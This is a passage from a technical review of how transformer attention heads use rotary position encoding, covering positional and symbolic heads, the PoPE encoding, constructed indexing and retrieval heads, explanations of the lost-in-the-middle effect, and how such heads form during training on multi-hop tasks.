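Urrutia and colleagues use the exclusion principle to argue that high scores on both measures at the highest frequencies correspond to even attention. But averaging over statements can hide a positional pattern that repeats with every statement, as in the earlier example with six-token statements.

Gemma's fastest frequency comes close to this. It rotates one radian per token, so a full turn takes 6.3 tokens. "Alice likes the color Red" and the line break after it are six tokens long if the name and the colour are one token each.

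The table shows how strong the effect could be for an exactly positional head with a single frequency θ and a logit of 3 cos(θt) at position t. The head's positional score is 1 on every swap, and the table gives the lowest symbolic score that any swap of two six-token statements could produce.

| Frequency | Tokens per full turn | Lowest symbolic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.97 |
| 0.866 | 7.3 | 0.60 |
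| 0.5 | 12.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 62.8 | 0.01 |

At one radian per token, the head would appear to spread its attention evenly, but swapping single tokens could reveal the positional pattern. At any of the four frequencies, the symbolic score for two tokens half a turn apart would be about 0.01 or less.

Results from the 2026 follow-up by Urrutia and colleagues, which swaps single tokens, fit this explanation. One of their small models learns to go back the number of places given in the prompt. Its average frequency is between 0.87 and 1 radian per token in the first four layers, which do this positional work, and about 0.005 in the last seven, which mainly pass the result on and behave symbolically. A second model, trained to follow matching letters, has averages between 0.003 and 0.09 in all layers. The fastest frequencies can therefore support sharply positional behaviour.

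This does not establish that they do so in Gemma. The small models process 17 tokens at a time, and the number task requires them to distinguish neighbouring positions exactly. The follow-up also reports an average frequency for each layer, not separate scores for each frequency.

Another explanation is that the fast pairs in Gemma are short. If the logits in the example ranged from −0.1 to 0.1 instead of −3 to 3, the attention would be almost even, and no swap could give a symbolic score below 0.98, even with single tokens. Barbero and colleagues found short fast pairs in most of Gemma 7B, so this is plausible for Gemma 2 too.

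Averaging over statements could affect only the few fastest frequencies. At 0.75 radians per token, the fifth fastest frequency in Gemma 2, the lowest possible symbolic score in the example is only 0.27. If high scores on both measures extend well below that frequency, short pairs are the more likely cause. The averaging effect is still only a possible explanation. Rescoring the fastest frequencies with swaps of single tokens would test it.

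Scoring only the list of statements also obscures the positional heads that Barbero and colleagues describe. From the final "color", a previous-token head attends to "the" in the unfinished answer, and the scores leave out that word. A head that relies on the fastest frequencies for position could therefore score high on both measures, or its scores could reflect something unrelated to its main function.

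### Encodings that separate content from position

If slow rotations serve content and faster ones serve position, a designer could separate the two. Some models already rotate only part of each query and key. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the unrotated part adds a term to the logit that matches content independently of position. A designer could also separate the two by layer. Urrutia and colleagues describe a 2025 design by Yang and colleagues that alternates layers with RoPE and layers without position encoding, which improved results, particularly on question answering.

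These designs leave the rotated pairs unchanged. In *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) propose a more thorough change, an encoding called PoPE. They point out that in RoPE, the angle between a query and key before rotation depends on the tokens and shifts the distance at which the logit is largest. In the earlier example, this distance was zero for "milk" and about one token for "tea". PoPE prevents such shifts within each frequency.

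PoPE no longer groups the entries of a query or key into pairs. It turns each entry into a positive length with the function σ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) and gives it a direction that depends only on position. The logit for a query at position i and a key at position j is

λⱼ = Σ σ(q_c) σ(k_c) cos((i − j)θ_c − δ_c)

The sum runs over all d entries, so there are twice as many frequencies as in RoPE. Training sets the offset δ_c, which determines each frequency's preferred distance and is the same for all tokens. A token's content can strengthen or weaken the response at a frequency without changing where it peaks.

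For a single frequency, all rows of the logit table therefore have the same shape and differ only in scale. But the effects of token and position still multiply, and a complete head sums many frequencies. Tokens can emphasise different frequencies, so their rows in the full table can peak at different positions. So a PoPE head could be neither positional nor symbolic, for example if it favours "milk" only two places back.

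Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested the encoding on a task that requires both kinds of information. The model gets a string of 20 to 40 different letters, one letter from the string and a shift of up to 15 places. It must find the given letter by its content, then name the letter that many places to its left or right. In the string "kRdPw", for example, two places to the left of "P" is "R". They trained an eight-layer transformer three times with each encoding, using a million examples.

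| Encoding | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| PoPE | 94.8% |
| RoPE on half of the entries | 28.5% |
| Penalty for distance (ALiBi) in half of the heads | 27.4% |
| RoPE | 11.2% |
| Learned position vectors | 10.1% |
| Fixed sinusoidal position vectors | 1.9% |

Leaving half of the entries unrotated helps, presumably because those entries can match content without interference from rotation, but the model still fails on most examples. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute the failures to the half that is still rotated, where content can shift the preferred distance. The experiment measures what models learn from a fairly small dataset, so it doesn't show that RoPE can't solve the task.

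On ordinary language the difference is much smaller. The table gives the perplexity of models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

| Parameters | RoPE | PoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 21.55 | 21.33 |
| 253 million | 18.88 | 18.55 |
| 774 million | 15.85 | 15.45 |

The improvement grows from 1 to 2.5 per cent over this range, but even the largest model is small by current standards. Average accuracy on six language tasks rose by 0.9, 0.02 and 0.7 percentage points. PoPE also predicted music and human DNA sequences slightly better than RoPE. However, it needs more computation. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues put the increase at about 6 per cent for the largest model on texts of 1,024 tokens and 17 per cent on texts of 4,096. Their implementation also uses twice as much memory for queries and keys.

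It is less clear that separating content from position causes the gain on language. Without the function σ, entries can be negative, which turns their direction by 180 degrees, so content can again affect the angle. The smallest model then has a perplexity of 21.57, no better than RoPE, which fits the explanation and suggests that the additional frequencies alone don't help. But replacing σ with a function that sets negative values to zero gives 21.55, also no better than RoPE, even though content cannot affect the angle in that version. The smooth shape of σ must therefore matter too, perhaps because it makes training easier.

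The encoding also changes which frequencies a model uses. In the 124-million-parameter RoPE model, queries and keys have large magnitudes at only a few frequencies. The PoPE model uses a wider range, including the highest frequencies in every layer except the first. The offsets δ_c started at zero and changed only at the higher frequencies. The model learned no preferred distance at the lower frequencies, which is consistent with using slow rotations mainly for content.

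## What each kind of head can and cannot compute

A head's rotation speed matters only if fast and slow rotation are useful for different things. To test this, Urrutia and colleagues devised three small tasks, worked out theoretically which kind of head could solve each one, and then trained one-layer models to check the theory. In every task, the last token of the prompt is the question.

| Task | What the model must return | Example prompt | Answer |
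|---|---|---|---|
| Index | The letter at a given position, counting from 0 | r d k p 2 | k |
| Retrieval | The pair that contains a given letter | r4 d1 k7 p2 k | k7 |
| Last match | The latest of several pairs with a given letter | r4 k1 d3 k7 p2 k | k7 |

Exactly one pair contains the letter in the question in the retrieval task, while at least two pairs with different numbers contain it in the last-match task. Urrutia and colleagues call the last-match task "partial induction", after induction heads, which also search for an earlier occurrence of the current token.

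### A symbolic head cannot index

Suppose a one-layer model has a single head, and the head acts symbolically on "r d k p 2". Each letter then keeps its logit wherever it stands. Swapping "r" and "k" gives "k d r p 2", which has the same letters, logits and question. The head's weighted average of the values is therefore the same for both prompts, as it is for "Anna paid Ben." and "Ben paid Anna." Anything the model computes from that average and the question is also the same. But the correct answer is "k" for the first prompt and "r" for the second, so the model gets at least one of them wrong.

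The proof places no conditions on how the head computes its logits and values, or on what the model does with the result. A bigger network after the head could not tell the two prompts apart, because it would receive the same input for both.

The proof requires a one-layer model, because in deeper models a symbolic head can use positions that earlier layers have written into the vectors.

A symbolic one-layer model can do no better than guess a common letter. If a prompt has 32 positions and its most frequent letter fills five of them, guessing that letter every time gives the correct answer to five of the 32 possible questions, or 16 per cent.

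### A simple positional head cannot retrieve

The opposite result needs more assumptions. Urrutia and colleagues prove it for what they call a simple head, in which each token in the vocabulary has its own entry in the vectors, the head's values are copies of the tokens, and the model returns the token that received the most attention.

Suppose such a head acts positionally on "r4 d1 k7 p2 k" and gives the correct answer, k7. The third place must then have the largest weight. Swapping d1 and k7 gives "r4 k7 d1 p2 k". The weights stay at their places, so the largest one now falls on d1, and the model returns d1 even though the correct answer is still k7.

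Both proofs assume only that the head is symbolic or positional on a single prompt. A head that acts positionally on one retrieval prompt fails on that prompt or on a rearranged version of it, however it behaves on other prompts.

### How a network after the head changes the result

In real transformers, a small neural network usually processes the attention layer's output. Urrutia and colleagues show that the second proof can fail when such a network is added. Each prompt in their counterexample has three tokens, which are two pairs made from the letters a and b and the numbers 0 and 1, followed by a letter as the question.

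The head uses a rotation of 180 degrees per token. It gives a logit of 1 to the first pair, −1 to the second and 0 to the question, whatever the tokens are. The attention weights are therefore fixed at 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the head acts positionally. The table shows the head's output for two prompts with the same answer.

| Prompt | Weight on a0 | Weight on b1 | Weight on the question b |
|---|---|---|---|
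| a0 b1 b | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| b1 a0 b | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Every token has its own entry in the vector, so the network can determine which tokens the prompt contains. For each possible pair, it checks whether the pair's weight is 0.67 or 0.09 and whether the question has the same letter. Only b1 passes both checks, so the model returns b1 for both prompts.

The head contributes very little here. Even if it spread its attention evenly, the network could still detect which tokens are present, which is all that retrieval requires. Urrutia and colleagues call the example rather artificial. With the 16 symbols and 32 numbers used in their training experiments, the network would need such a check for each of 512 pairs.

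The example explains why the two results differ in strength. A positional head can pass on all the information needed for retrieval and leave a later step to select the answer, but a symbolic head in a one-layer model loses the order of the tokens, which no later step can restore. The second proof therefore applies less to real models than the first, since real models have both networks and further layers. *Positional Attention* reaches a compatible conclusion about whole models whose attention depends only on position. They do well where the solution relies on position, but may need more layers for some other tasks.

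### Building an indexing head

Urrutia and colleagues also construct a purely positional head that indexes, using RoPE with a single frequency θ. All its keys are the same vector v before rotation, so the tokens cannot affect the logits. RoPE then turns the key at position i by iθ, which spreads the keys out like the hours on a clock face. The query matrix turns each number t into a vector that, after its own rotation, points in the same direction as the key at position t. If v has length 1, the logit at position i is

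λᵢ = cos((t − i)θ)

This is largest at i = t. For prompts of n letters, Urrutia and colleagues choose θ = π/n, so the keys cover about half a circle. The table gives the logits for eight letters, an angle of π/8 (22.5 degrees) and a question about position 5. The weights exclude the question's own position.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −0.38 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.92 | **1.00** | 0.92 | 0.71 |
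| Weight | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | **0.18** | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The head looks at the right place, but only just. Position 5 has a weight of 0.18, and its neighbours have 0.17 each. (The paper uses the vector (1/2, 1/2) for v, which is shorter than a unit vector. This halves the logits and makes the margin thinner still.)

That is enough if all eight letters are different. But the model returns the letter with the most total attention, so if positions 4 and 6 hold the same letter, that letter gets 0.34 and the model returns it instead of the correct one. Under the theorem, the answer should be correct for every prompt of the given length, but with an ordinary softmax this head gets some prompts wrong.

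The follow-up by Urrutia and colleagues solves this by multiplying all logits by a large number, which keeps their order but moves attention towards the largest one. In the example, a factor of 11 gives position 5 about 51 per cent of the attention and each neighbour 22 per cent. Repeated letters then no longer matter, because the target outweighs all other positions together. The follow-up proves that a large enough factor works for all prompts up to a fixed length, because there are only finitely many such prompts.

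A model can learn such a factor by making its queries and keys longer. But the factor has to grow roughly with the square of the prompt's length, because neighbouring keys are closer together in longer prompts. With 32 letters and an angle of π/32, the factor is already about 160.

A larger angle would separate neighbours better, but positions a full circle apart would get the same logit, as with the previous-token head described earlier. Urrutia and colleagues therefore give 2π/n as the limit, which is one full turn over the prompt.

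### Counting back from the question

The follow-up applies the same idea to relative positions. Its model uses the head described earlier that reads a number s at the question and attends s places back. The model copies the token at that position only if the token is a letter.

The head's values determine this choice, rather than its attention. Numbers have a value of zero, so if the head attends to a number, it adds nothing and the original token remains. Letters have a value of twice their own vector, which outweighs the original token when the model adds the two. The head therefore remains positional, even though the model's output depends on whether the head attends to a number or a letter. The follow-up uses this operation as one step of the multi-hop tasks in its training experiments.

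The follow-up's proof that the peak is unique at any length requires an angle that is not a rational fraction of a full turn. The paper states a slightly different condition, that the angle be irrational. An angle of π/8 is irrational, but it is one sixteenth of a turn, so positions 16 apart get the same logit.

### Building a retrieval head

The solution to the retrieval task uses the same geometry, with letters in place of positions. Urrutia and colleagues spread the letters evenly around a circle. The key of a pair points toward its letter and does not depend on its number, and the query points toward the letter in the question. Neither is rotated by position. The logit is the cosine of the angle between the two letters, so a matching letter gets a logit of 1 and every other letter gets less.

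With the four letters r, d, k and p, neighbours on the circle are 90 degrees apart. A question about "k" gives k7 a logit of 1, d1 and p2 a logit of 0, and r4, on the opposite side, a logit of −1. These logits don't change when the pairs swap places, so the head is purely symbolic. With 16 letters, neighbours are 22.5 degrees apart and the closest wrong letter gets a logit of 0.92. This margin is as thin as in the indexing example, but it depends on the number of letters rather than the length of the prompt.

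The follow-up shows that the head can tolerate a little rotation. If neighbouring letters are ω apart and the longest prompt has n₀ tokens, it suffices that

θ < ω/(2n₀)

Under this condition, rotation turns the matching key away from the query by less than ω/2. A key with another letter starts at least ω away and rotation can bring it no closer than ω/2, so the matching key always gets the highest logit. The follow-up describes the resulting head as purely symbolic, but this is strictly true only for θ = 0, because any rotation makes the logits vary slightly with position.

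### Finding the latest match

A symbolic head cannot solve the last-match task, for the same reason it cannot solve indexing. Swapping k1 and k7 in "r4 k1 d3 k7 p2 k" changes the answer but not the head's output. A simple positional head cannot solve the task either. If its largest weight is at the fourth place, moving d3 there makes the model return d3, which does not contain the right letter.

Urrutia and colleagues conclude that a simple head that solves the task acts neither positionally nor symbolically on any of its prompts. The claim about positional behaviour needs an exception, because the argument requires at least one pair with another letter, and a prompt such as "k1 k7 k" has none. The solution they construct gives pairs with the same letter the same key, so it acts positionally on this prompt and still answers correctly.

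That solution is the head described earlier that compares letters at frequency zero and uses a second, slow frequency θ₂ to favour recent positions. If φ is the angle between a pair's letter and the letter in the question, and the pair is d places back, its logit is

cos φ + cos(dθ₂)

Suppose there are eight letters, 45 degrees apart, and θ₂ is 4 degrees. The table gives the logits for two matching pairs and for the strongest possible competitor.

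| Pair | Letter term | Recency term | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, 3 places back | 1.00 | 0.98 | **1.98** |
| Match, 8 places back | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| Neighbouring letter, 1 place back | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.71 |

The later match gets the highest logit, and even the earlier match scores higher than the wrong letter. If θ₂ is too large, a recent wrong letter can score higher than an older match. When θ₂ is 10 degrees, for example, a match seven places back has a logit of 1.34, while a neighbouring letter one place back has 1.69.

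In the training experiments, models with a single frequency failed at this task. Models with one frequency fixed at zero and a second above zero succeeded as long as the second was not too high. In principle, though, a single slow frequency can both match the letter and favor the latest match. In the follow-up's retrieval head, a small rotation of θ per place gives a match d places back a logit of cos(dθ), which is higher for later matches. With the same eight letters and a rotation of 2 degrees, the match three places back gets 0.995, the one eight places back gets 0.961, and no other letter within that distance gets more than 0.875.

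The difficulty is probably in learning this. With 16 letters and 32 pairs, the condition for the retrieval head allows a frequency of at most about 0.35 degrees per token. The logits of two matches at the last two places then differ by about 0.00006. A second frequency lets training adjust the strength of the match and the preference for recent positions separately.

The one-frequency models became less accurate as the angle increased. Urrutia and colleagues suggest that recognising the letters is the harder part of this task, because the model has to distinguish many letters but only two positions. Accuracy may also have fallen because a fast rotation makes it difficult even to find the matching pairs. A head without rotation can find them and guess between them, so it can be right half of the time if there are two pairs and either order is equally likely.

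### Training with one frequency at a time

For the index and retrieval tasks, Urrutia and colleagues trained a separate model from scratch at each of ten angles. Each model had one layer, one head and one RoPE frequency.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt | 32, plus the question |
| Vocabulary | 16 symbols and 32 numbers |
| Training examples | 40,960 |
| Validation examples | 20,480 |
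| Training | 100 epochs, in batches of 64 |

In the retrieval task, the models had to return only the number that belongs to the given symbol. The rotation angle per token was π/33 multiplied by 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.5 or 2. These settings range from no rotation to one full turn of the keys over the 33 tokens.

Index models solved their task properly at the larger angles in this range and did poorly at the small ones. Retrieval models did well at small angles and lost accuracy as the angle increased. The paper plots the accuracies as curves.

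The theory predicts failure at indexing only when the angle is exactly zero, where the head is symbolic. At each of the other nine angles, the constructed head has its largest logit at the correct position, but the amount it must scale up its logits depends on the angle. The last column of the table gives the scaling factor needed for a target in the middle of 32 positions to get more than half of the attention.

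| Multiple of π/33 | Rotation per token | Rotation over 33 tokens | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | none is enough |
| 0.01 | 0.05° | 1.8° | about 1,700,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.5° | 18° | about 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.7° | 90° | about 690 |
| 1 | 5.5° | 180° | about 170 |
| 2 | 10.9° | 360° | about 44 |

If queries and keys are equally long, a factor of 17,000 would require each to have a length of about 130. Gradient training is unlikely to reach that length in 100 epochs, so the poor results at low angles probably reflect a limit on what the models can learn, not on what they could represent.

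The sweep also ends where the keys would start to overlap, so it does not test indexing at frequencies that are too high, where the construction also predicts errors.

The index models learned much the same arrangement as the construction. In Urrutia and colleagues' plots, the queries had a different angle for each position in question, while the keys clustered around the single direction mentioned earlier.

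In these experiments, setting the frequency directly changed the accuracy, so Urrutia and colleagues describe the relation between frequency and performance as causal. The measurements on Gemma and the other pretrained models cannot show this, because symbolic behaviour and low frequencies occur together in those models and either could be a by-product of something else. The causal description is justified for models with one head and one frequency, but a real head has dozens of frequencies, and training can rely on others if one is unsuitable.

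They also note that the accuracy curves closely resemble the scores for each frequency in Gemma. The comparison holds for the shapes of the curves but not for the angles, because the total rotation over the prompt is what matters. An angle of π/33 makes half a turn over 33 tokens, but almost 23 turns over a list of 1,500 tokens like Gemma's. A frequency well suited to indexing in the small models would therefore be far too fast for the same construction in the long list.

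### Where in the prompt the errors fall

At unsuitable frequencies, accuracy depended on where in the prompt the answer was. Index models with too low a frequency did best when the answer was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. Retrieval models with too high a frequency showed the opposite pattern.

Urrutia and colleagues explain both shapes by the largest attention weight in their constructed heads, which is the weight on the correct answer. The table gives this weight for prompts with eight places. The index head rotates by π/8 per token, as in the example above. The simplified retrieval head rotates by π/9 because the question is a ninth position in its proof.

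| Place of the answer | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Retrieval | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

In the index head, a position's closest competitors are its neighbours. A middle position has them on both sides, while the first and last positions have them on only one. In the proof, the target moves right one position at a time, and each step adds a competitor on the left and removes the most distant one on the right. In the first half of the prompt, the added competitor is closer to the target than the removed one, so the target's weight falls. In the second half, the added competitor is farther away, so the weight rises again.

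The proof for retrieval uses the simple head described earlier, which has to find one sought token among identical fillers. The further back a key is, the further rotation turns it from the query, so the query cannot match the sought token equally well at all distances. If the keys make half a turn over the prompt, the best compromise is a query that matches the sought token exactly in the middle. The logits of the sought token and the filler are then far apart in the middle but almost equal at the ends, so the head can hardly distinguish the two there.

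Both proofs concern attention weights, but accuracy depends on more than those weights. The U-shape for indexing holds at every angle below one full turn, including angles at which the trained models do well, so it cannot by itself explain why errors appear at low frequencies. The U-shape is also very shallow at low frequencies in the constructed head. With eight places and a tenth of the angle in the table, the weight is 0.127 at the ends and 0.126 in the middle.

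Trained models can learn queries other than the constructed ones, which may make their U-shape much deeper. To single out a middle position, the query has to point exactly at its key, and the neighbours' logits are then lower by only 1 − cos θ. For the first or last position, the query can point well beyond the end of the row of keys, so that the logits fall steadily from that end, by up to sin θ at the first step. When θ is 0.1 times π/33, the target's logit leads its nearest competitor by 0.00005 in the middle and by up to 0.0095 at the ends, about 200 times as much. A model with too low a frequency could therefore learn to find the first and last positions long before any in between. Inspecting the trained queries would test this, since those for the end positions would point beyond the keys.

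The proof for retrieval covers one angle, π/n, and vectors of length 1. It also assumes that the head keeps the logits of the sought token positive and those of the filler negative, by as wide a margin as possible at every position. This is natural if the answer is equally likely to be anywhere. If most answers in the training data were near the end, training would presumably shift the query toward those positions, and the peak would move with it.

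### The likeness to "lost in the middle"

Urrutia and colleagues compare the U-shape in indexing to the "lost in the middle" effect, which Liu and colleagues described in a 2024 paper. Language models tend to use information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle.

The index models' curve has the same shape as the lost-in-the-middle effect, but the tasks differ. Tests of lost in the middle typically require a model to find a fact by its content, such as the answer to a question in one of many documents. Retrieval is the closest of the small tasks, and its curve bends the other way. The index models could explain the effect only if large models find such facts at least partly by position, using frequencies too low for that purpose.

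Several other explanations need neither a special task nor RoPE. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U-shape is present before training begins, even without position encoding. In a model with many layers, the causal mask lets the earliest tokens enter the averages of all later tokens at every layer, so their influence accumulates. The last token keeps its influence because residual connections carry its vector past each layer unchanged. The influence of middle tokens is on the order of 1/(H − 1)!, where H is the number of layers. This is about one forty-millionth for 12 layers, but 1 for a single layer, so the mechanism cannot explain the U-shape in the one-layer index models.

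Other work also treats the two ends separately. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) describes lost in the middle as a bias towards early tokens combined with a bias towards late tokens. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) derives the advantage of early tokens from the causal mask, as Chowdhury does, but attributes the advantage of late tokens to a positional bias towards tokens close to the output.

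*Lost in the Middle* (2025), a study with almost the same title as the paper by Liu and colleagues, attributes the U-shape more to the training data. In its experiments, training on tasks that require recall over a long stretch of text produced an advantage for early items, and training on tasks weighted towards recent items produced one for late items. Training on both together produced the U-shape. Architecture also contributed, since attention sinks and left-to-right processing strengthened the advantage for early items.

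In all these accounts, one end of the U can change without the other, for example if the training data require less recall over long distances. In the constructed index head, the curve is symmetrical, and both ends have the same cause: each has neighbours on only one side. An intervention that removed only one end of the U in a large model would therefore be evidence against the index explanation.

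In the closest parallel from pretrained models, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that positional information becomes vague in the middle of a list. This is lookup by position, as in the index task, and it fails in the same place. We don't yet know whether low frequencies are responsible. One could test this by finding the heads that carry the positional information, keeping only their slower rotations, and checking whether the middle of the list becomes even less precise.

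## How the two kinds of head form during training

The tasks in the previous section need only one look-up. In their 2026 follow-up, Urrutia and colleagues devised tasks that need up to four look-ups, each starting from the result of the previous one. They trained one model to follow numbers and another to follow letters, and computed the positional and symbolic scores throughout training.

### The number task and the letter task

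In the number task, the prompt starts with letters and continues with numbers. Each number gives the distance back to the next token on the path, and the path ends at a letter. Here is a shortened prompt:

d k r p 3 1 4 2

The path starts at the last token, the 2. Two places back is the 1, one place back from the 1 is the 3, and three places back from the 3 is "k", the answer. The path takes three hops and does not include the 4.

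In the letter task, every token is a pair. The pairs at the start consist of a letter and a number, and the rest consist of two letters. The second letter of a pair is the first letter of the next pair on the path:

d4 e7 f2 g1 ae ba hf cb

The path again takes three hops, from "cb" to "ba" to "ae" to "e7". Swapping the first two tokens changes the answer to the number prompt from "k" to "d", but the answer to the letter prompt is still "e7".

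Each full prompt starts with eight possible answers, followed by eight tokens that encode the paths, and ends with one query token. The model follows the design of GPT-J, a 2021 language model, but is much smaller.

| Setting | Value for each task |
|---|---|
| Layers | 12 |
| Heads per layer | 1 |
| Entries per token vector | 128 |
| Position encoding | RoPE |
| Tokens per prompt | 17 |
| Examples | 480,000 |
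| Split | 90% training, 0.5% validation, 9.5% test |
| Hops | 1 to 4, in equal shares |

The vocabularies are similar in size, with 136 tokens in the number task and 128 in the letter task. Each letter pair is a single token, so the model has to learn from examples that "ba" and "ae" share a letter.

The training loss covers only the answer, which the model predicts at the last token. Ordinary language models learn to predict the next token at every position. The earlier tokens have no targets here, so the model learns to process them only as far as this helps it predict the answer. Urrutia and colleagues also balanced the answers and their places for each number of hops, so a model that always picked the first of the eight possible answers would be right only about one time in eight.

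### From even attention to pure heads

Both scores start high in every layer. The initial weights are random and centred on zero, so the logits hardly differ and the attention is almost even. Swapping two tokens with equal attention gives a value of 1 for both scores.

During training, one of a head's two scores falls while the other stays high or returns to a high value. By the time accuracy peaks, each head is purely positional or purely symbolic. The number model has positional heads in its early layers and symbolic heads in its later ones, while the letter model uses only symbolic heads.

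The number model thus has the same order of layers as Gemma and the other pretrained models. The letter model has the same architecture but lacks this order, so RoPE and depth alone do not produce it. This makes it more plausible that the order in the pretrained models also depends on the task.

Urrutia and colleagues count pure heads with tolerances of 0.1 and 0.05. The stricter tolerance delays the counts slightly but hardly changes the shape of the curves. An exactly positional head meets it only by giving one of two swapped positions about 40 times as much attention as the other, twice the ratio needed for a tolerance of 0.1. A head therefore becomes pure largely by focusing its attention more sharply.

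A link between purity and accuracy is to be expected on these tasks. Each layer has only one head, and the simplest way for it to copy one token out of 17 is to put nearly all its attention on that token. The heads of an accurate model are therefore likely to be sharply focused, and most sharply focused heads that respond consistently to swaps will count as pure. The link is less informative than which of the two scores, positional or symbolic, stays high.

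The study also plots entropy, a measure of how evenly attention is spread. It rescales each layer's entropy so that the highest value during training is 1 and the lowest is 0. The curves therefore show when a layer's attention became more focused, but not whether one layer's attention is more focused than another's.

### Three operations in the trained models

To find out what the pure heads do, Urrutia and colleagues inspected the attention on prompts that the models solved correctly. They describe the computation with three idealised operations:

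- **Selective index:** the operation from the previous section, in which a number copies the token that many places back if it is a letter.
- **Retrieval:** a pair of letters attends to the earlier pair that begins with its second letter, and copies that pair.
- **Reflexive:** a token keeps what it has.

The operation runs at every token simultaneously. The table shows selective index applied to the number prompt and retrieval applied to the letter prompt, with changes in bold.

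| Step | Number task | Letter task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | d k r p 3 1 4 2 | d4 e7 f2 g1 ae ba hf cb |
| 1 | d k r p **k** 1 **r** 2 | d4 e7 f2 g1 **e7 ae f2 ba** |
| 2 | d k r p k **k** r 2 | d4 e7 f2 g1 e7 **e7** f2 **ae** |
| 3 | d k r p k k r **k** | d4 e7 f2 g1 e7 e7 f2 **e7** |

In the number task, the answer moves along the path towards the last token, which stays a 2 until the "k" is two places away. In the letter task, the last token changes at every step and holds each pair on the path in turn. Both prompts take one step per hop, and after that the model only has to keep the answer until the last layer.

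The trained number model follows this scheme in a four-hop example. The first layer copies the letter to the last number on the path, and the second layer copies it to the number before that. The last token already attends to the right place in the second and third layers, but it copies nothing because no letter has arrived there yet. It copies the answer in the fourth layer.

The rotation frequencies fit this account, since four layers have fast rotations and the maximum number of hops is also four. The fifth layer averages 0.27 radians per token, which is slower than these four layers but faster than the layers after it. In the second layer, the keys for the same example also point in similar directions, as in the constructed index head.

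The reflexive operation is harder to classify. Urrutia and colleagues note that either kind of head could perform it, and they consider it a nontrivial finding that the trained models do so symbolically. What we can learn from this finding depends on where the last token attends. If it attends almost entirely to itself, the scores measure only the little attention it gives to other tokens, because the swaps never move the query. If it instead attends to earlier tokens that also hold the answer, such as the other copies of "k" in the table, the symbolic score measures the head's main behaviour.

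A reflexive layer may also contribute nothing, because the residual connections could preserve the answer without the head. The evidence supports the claim that Urrutia and colleagues' number model has both positional and symbolic heads, but not their stronger claim that the number task requires both.

### Learning the hops one by one or together

The number model learns to solve one-hop prompts first, then those with two, three and four hops. Urrutia and colleagues attribute this order to the number of positional heads. Each additional hop needs another layer that can do selective indexing, and the number of pure positional heads rises in steps. By then, the model already has enough symbolic heads to carry the answer to the last layer.

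The operations suggest why the positional heads might appear one after another. A second indexing layer is useful only once an earlier layer has copied a letter to an intermediate number. Before that, the second layer has nothing to copy, so attending to the right place would do little to lower the training loss.

The letter model learns all four kinds of prompt at nearly the same time. Urrutia and colleagues attribute this to the final layer, whose head is the last required symbolic head to become pure. Every prompt passes through that layer, however many hops it has.

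This explanation is less complete. A one-hop prompt needs only one retrieval, so the last layer should only have to keep the answer, which the residual connection can do. The head might interfere with the answer until it becomes pure, or it might do some of the retrieval itself. Switching off the head's output shortly before accuracy rises would distinguish these possibilities, because one-hop accuracy should improve if the head was interfering.

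Shortcuts could also contribute. Urrutia and colleagues mention that models sometimes learn to make more than one hop in a layer, which is possible if a token's vector keeps the original pair alongside the copied one. In the letter prompt above, after the first step, "cb" has copied "ba" and "ae" has copied "e7". In the second step, "cb" can attend to "ae", the original pair that begins with "a", and copy the "e7" already stored there, which completes three hops in two steps. A model with this shortcut would learn two-hop and three-hop prompts together. Counting the layers before the answer reaches the last token would show whether the letter model uses it.

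### Association and cause

The link between pure heads and accuracy is an association in time. Urrutia and colleagues also trained only two models, one for each task. With different random starting weights, the heads might become pure in a different order, or the letter model might learn the hops separately.

Removing a head from a finished model can show that the model now needs that head, but not that the head's formation gave the model its ability (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026, a review of interpretability research). To study formation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture by building the contribution of a previous-token head into the attention computation itself, so that the induction mechanism could form within a single layer.

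A similar change to the number model would make its first layer attend, from the start of training, to the token the correct number of places back. The model should then learn to solve two-hop prompts sooner, provided that the missing positional head is what delays it.

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, intervened in the training of two-layer models on a task that requires induction, with five runs per condition. In one condition, a penalty pushed the sine term in the RoPE logit to zero. This term lets a head distinguish a token one place back from a token one place ahead. The induction mechanism formed after 940 steps on average without the penalty and took about 1.4 times as long with it, but the models became just as capable. The previous-token head still formed, using only the cosine terms.

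Li separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that a trained model depends on a mechanism, that training finds this mechanism faster than others, and that the task cannot be solved without it. The results for the number model support the second claim at most. The proof that a symbolic head cannot index applies to one-layer models, but a 12-layer model might use the causal mask to write positions into its token vectors and then find the right position with symbolic heads. Training the number model without rotation would show whether it can learn to do this and how much longer that takes.

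### Variable binding in a larger model

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) studies a task close to the letter task. The model reads short programs with lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and must give the value of one variable. Each program has 16 such lines and a final line with the question. The answer is one to four hops away, and other assignments are distractors. The model has 12 layers with eight heads each and about 38 million parameters, and it was trained on 450,000 programs.

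Its accuracy rose in two jumps, with a different strategy in each phase.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Guess a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Take the number from one of the first two lines |
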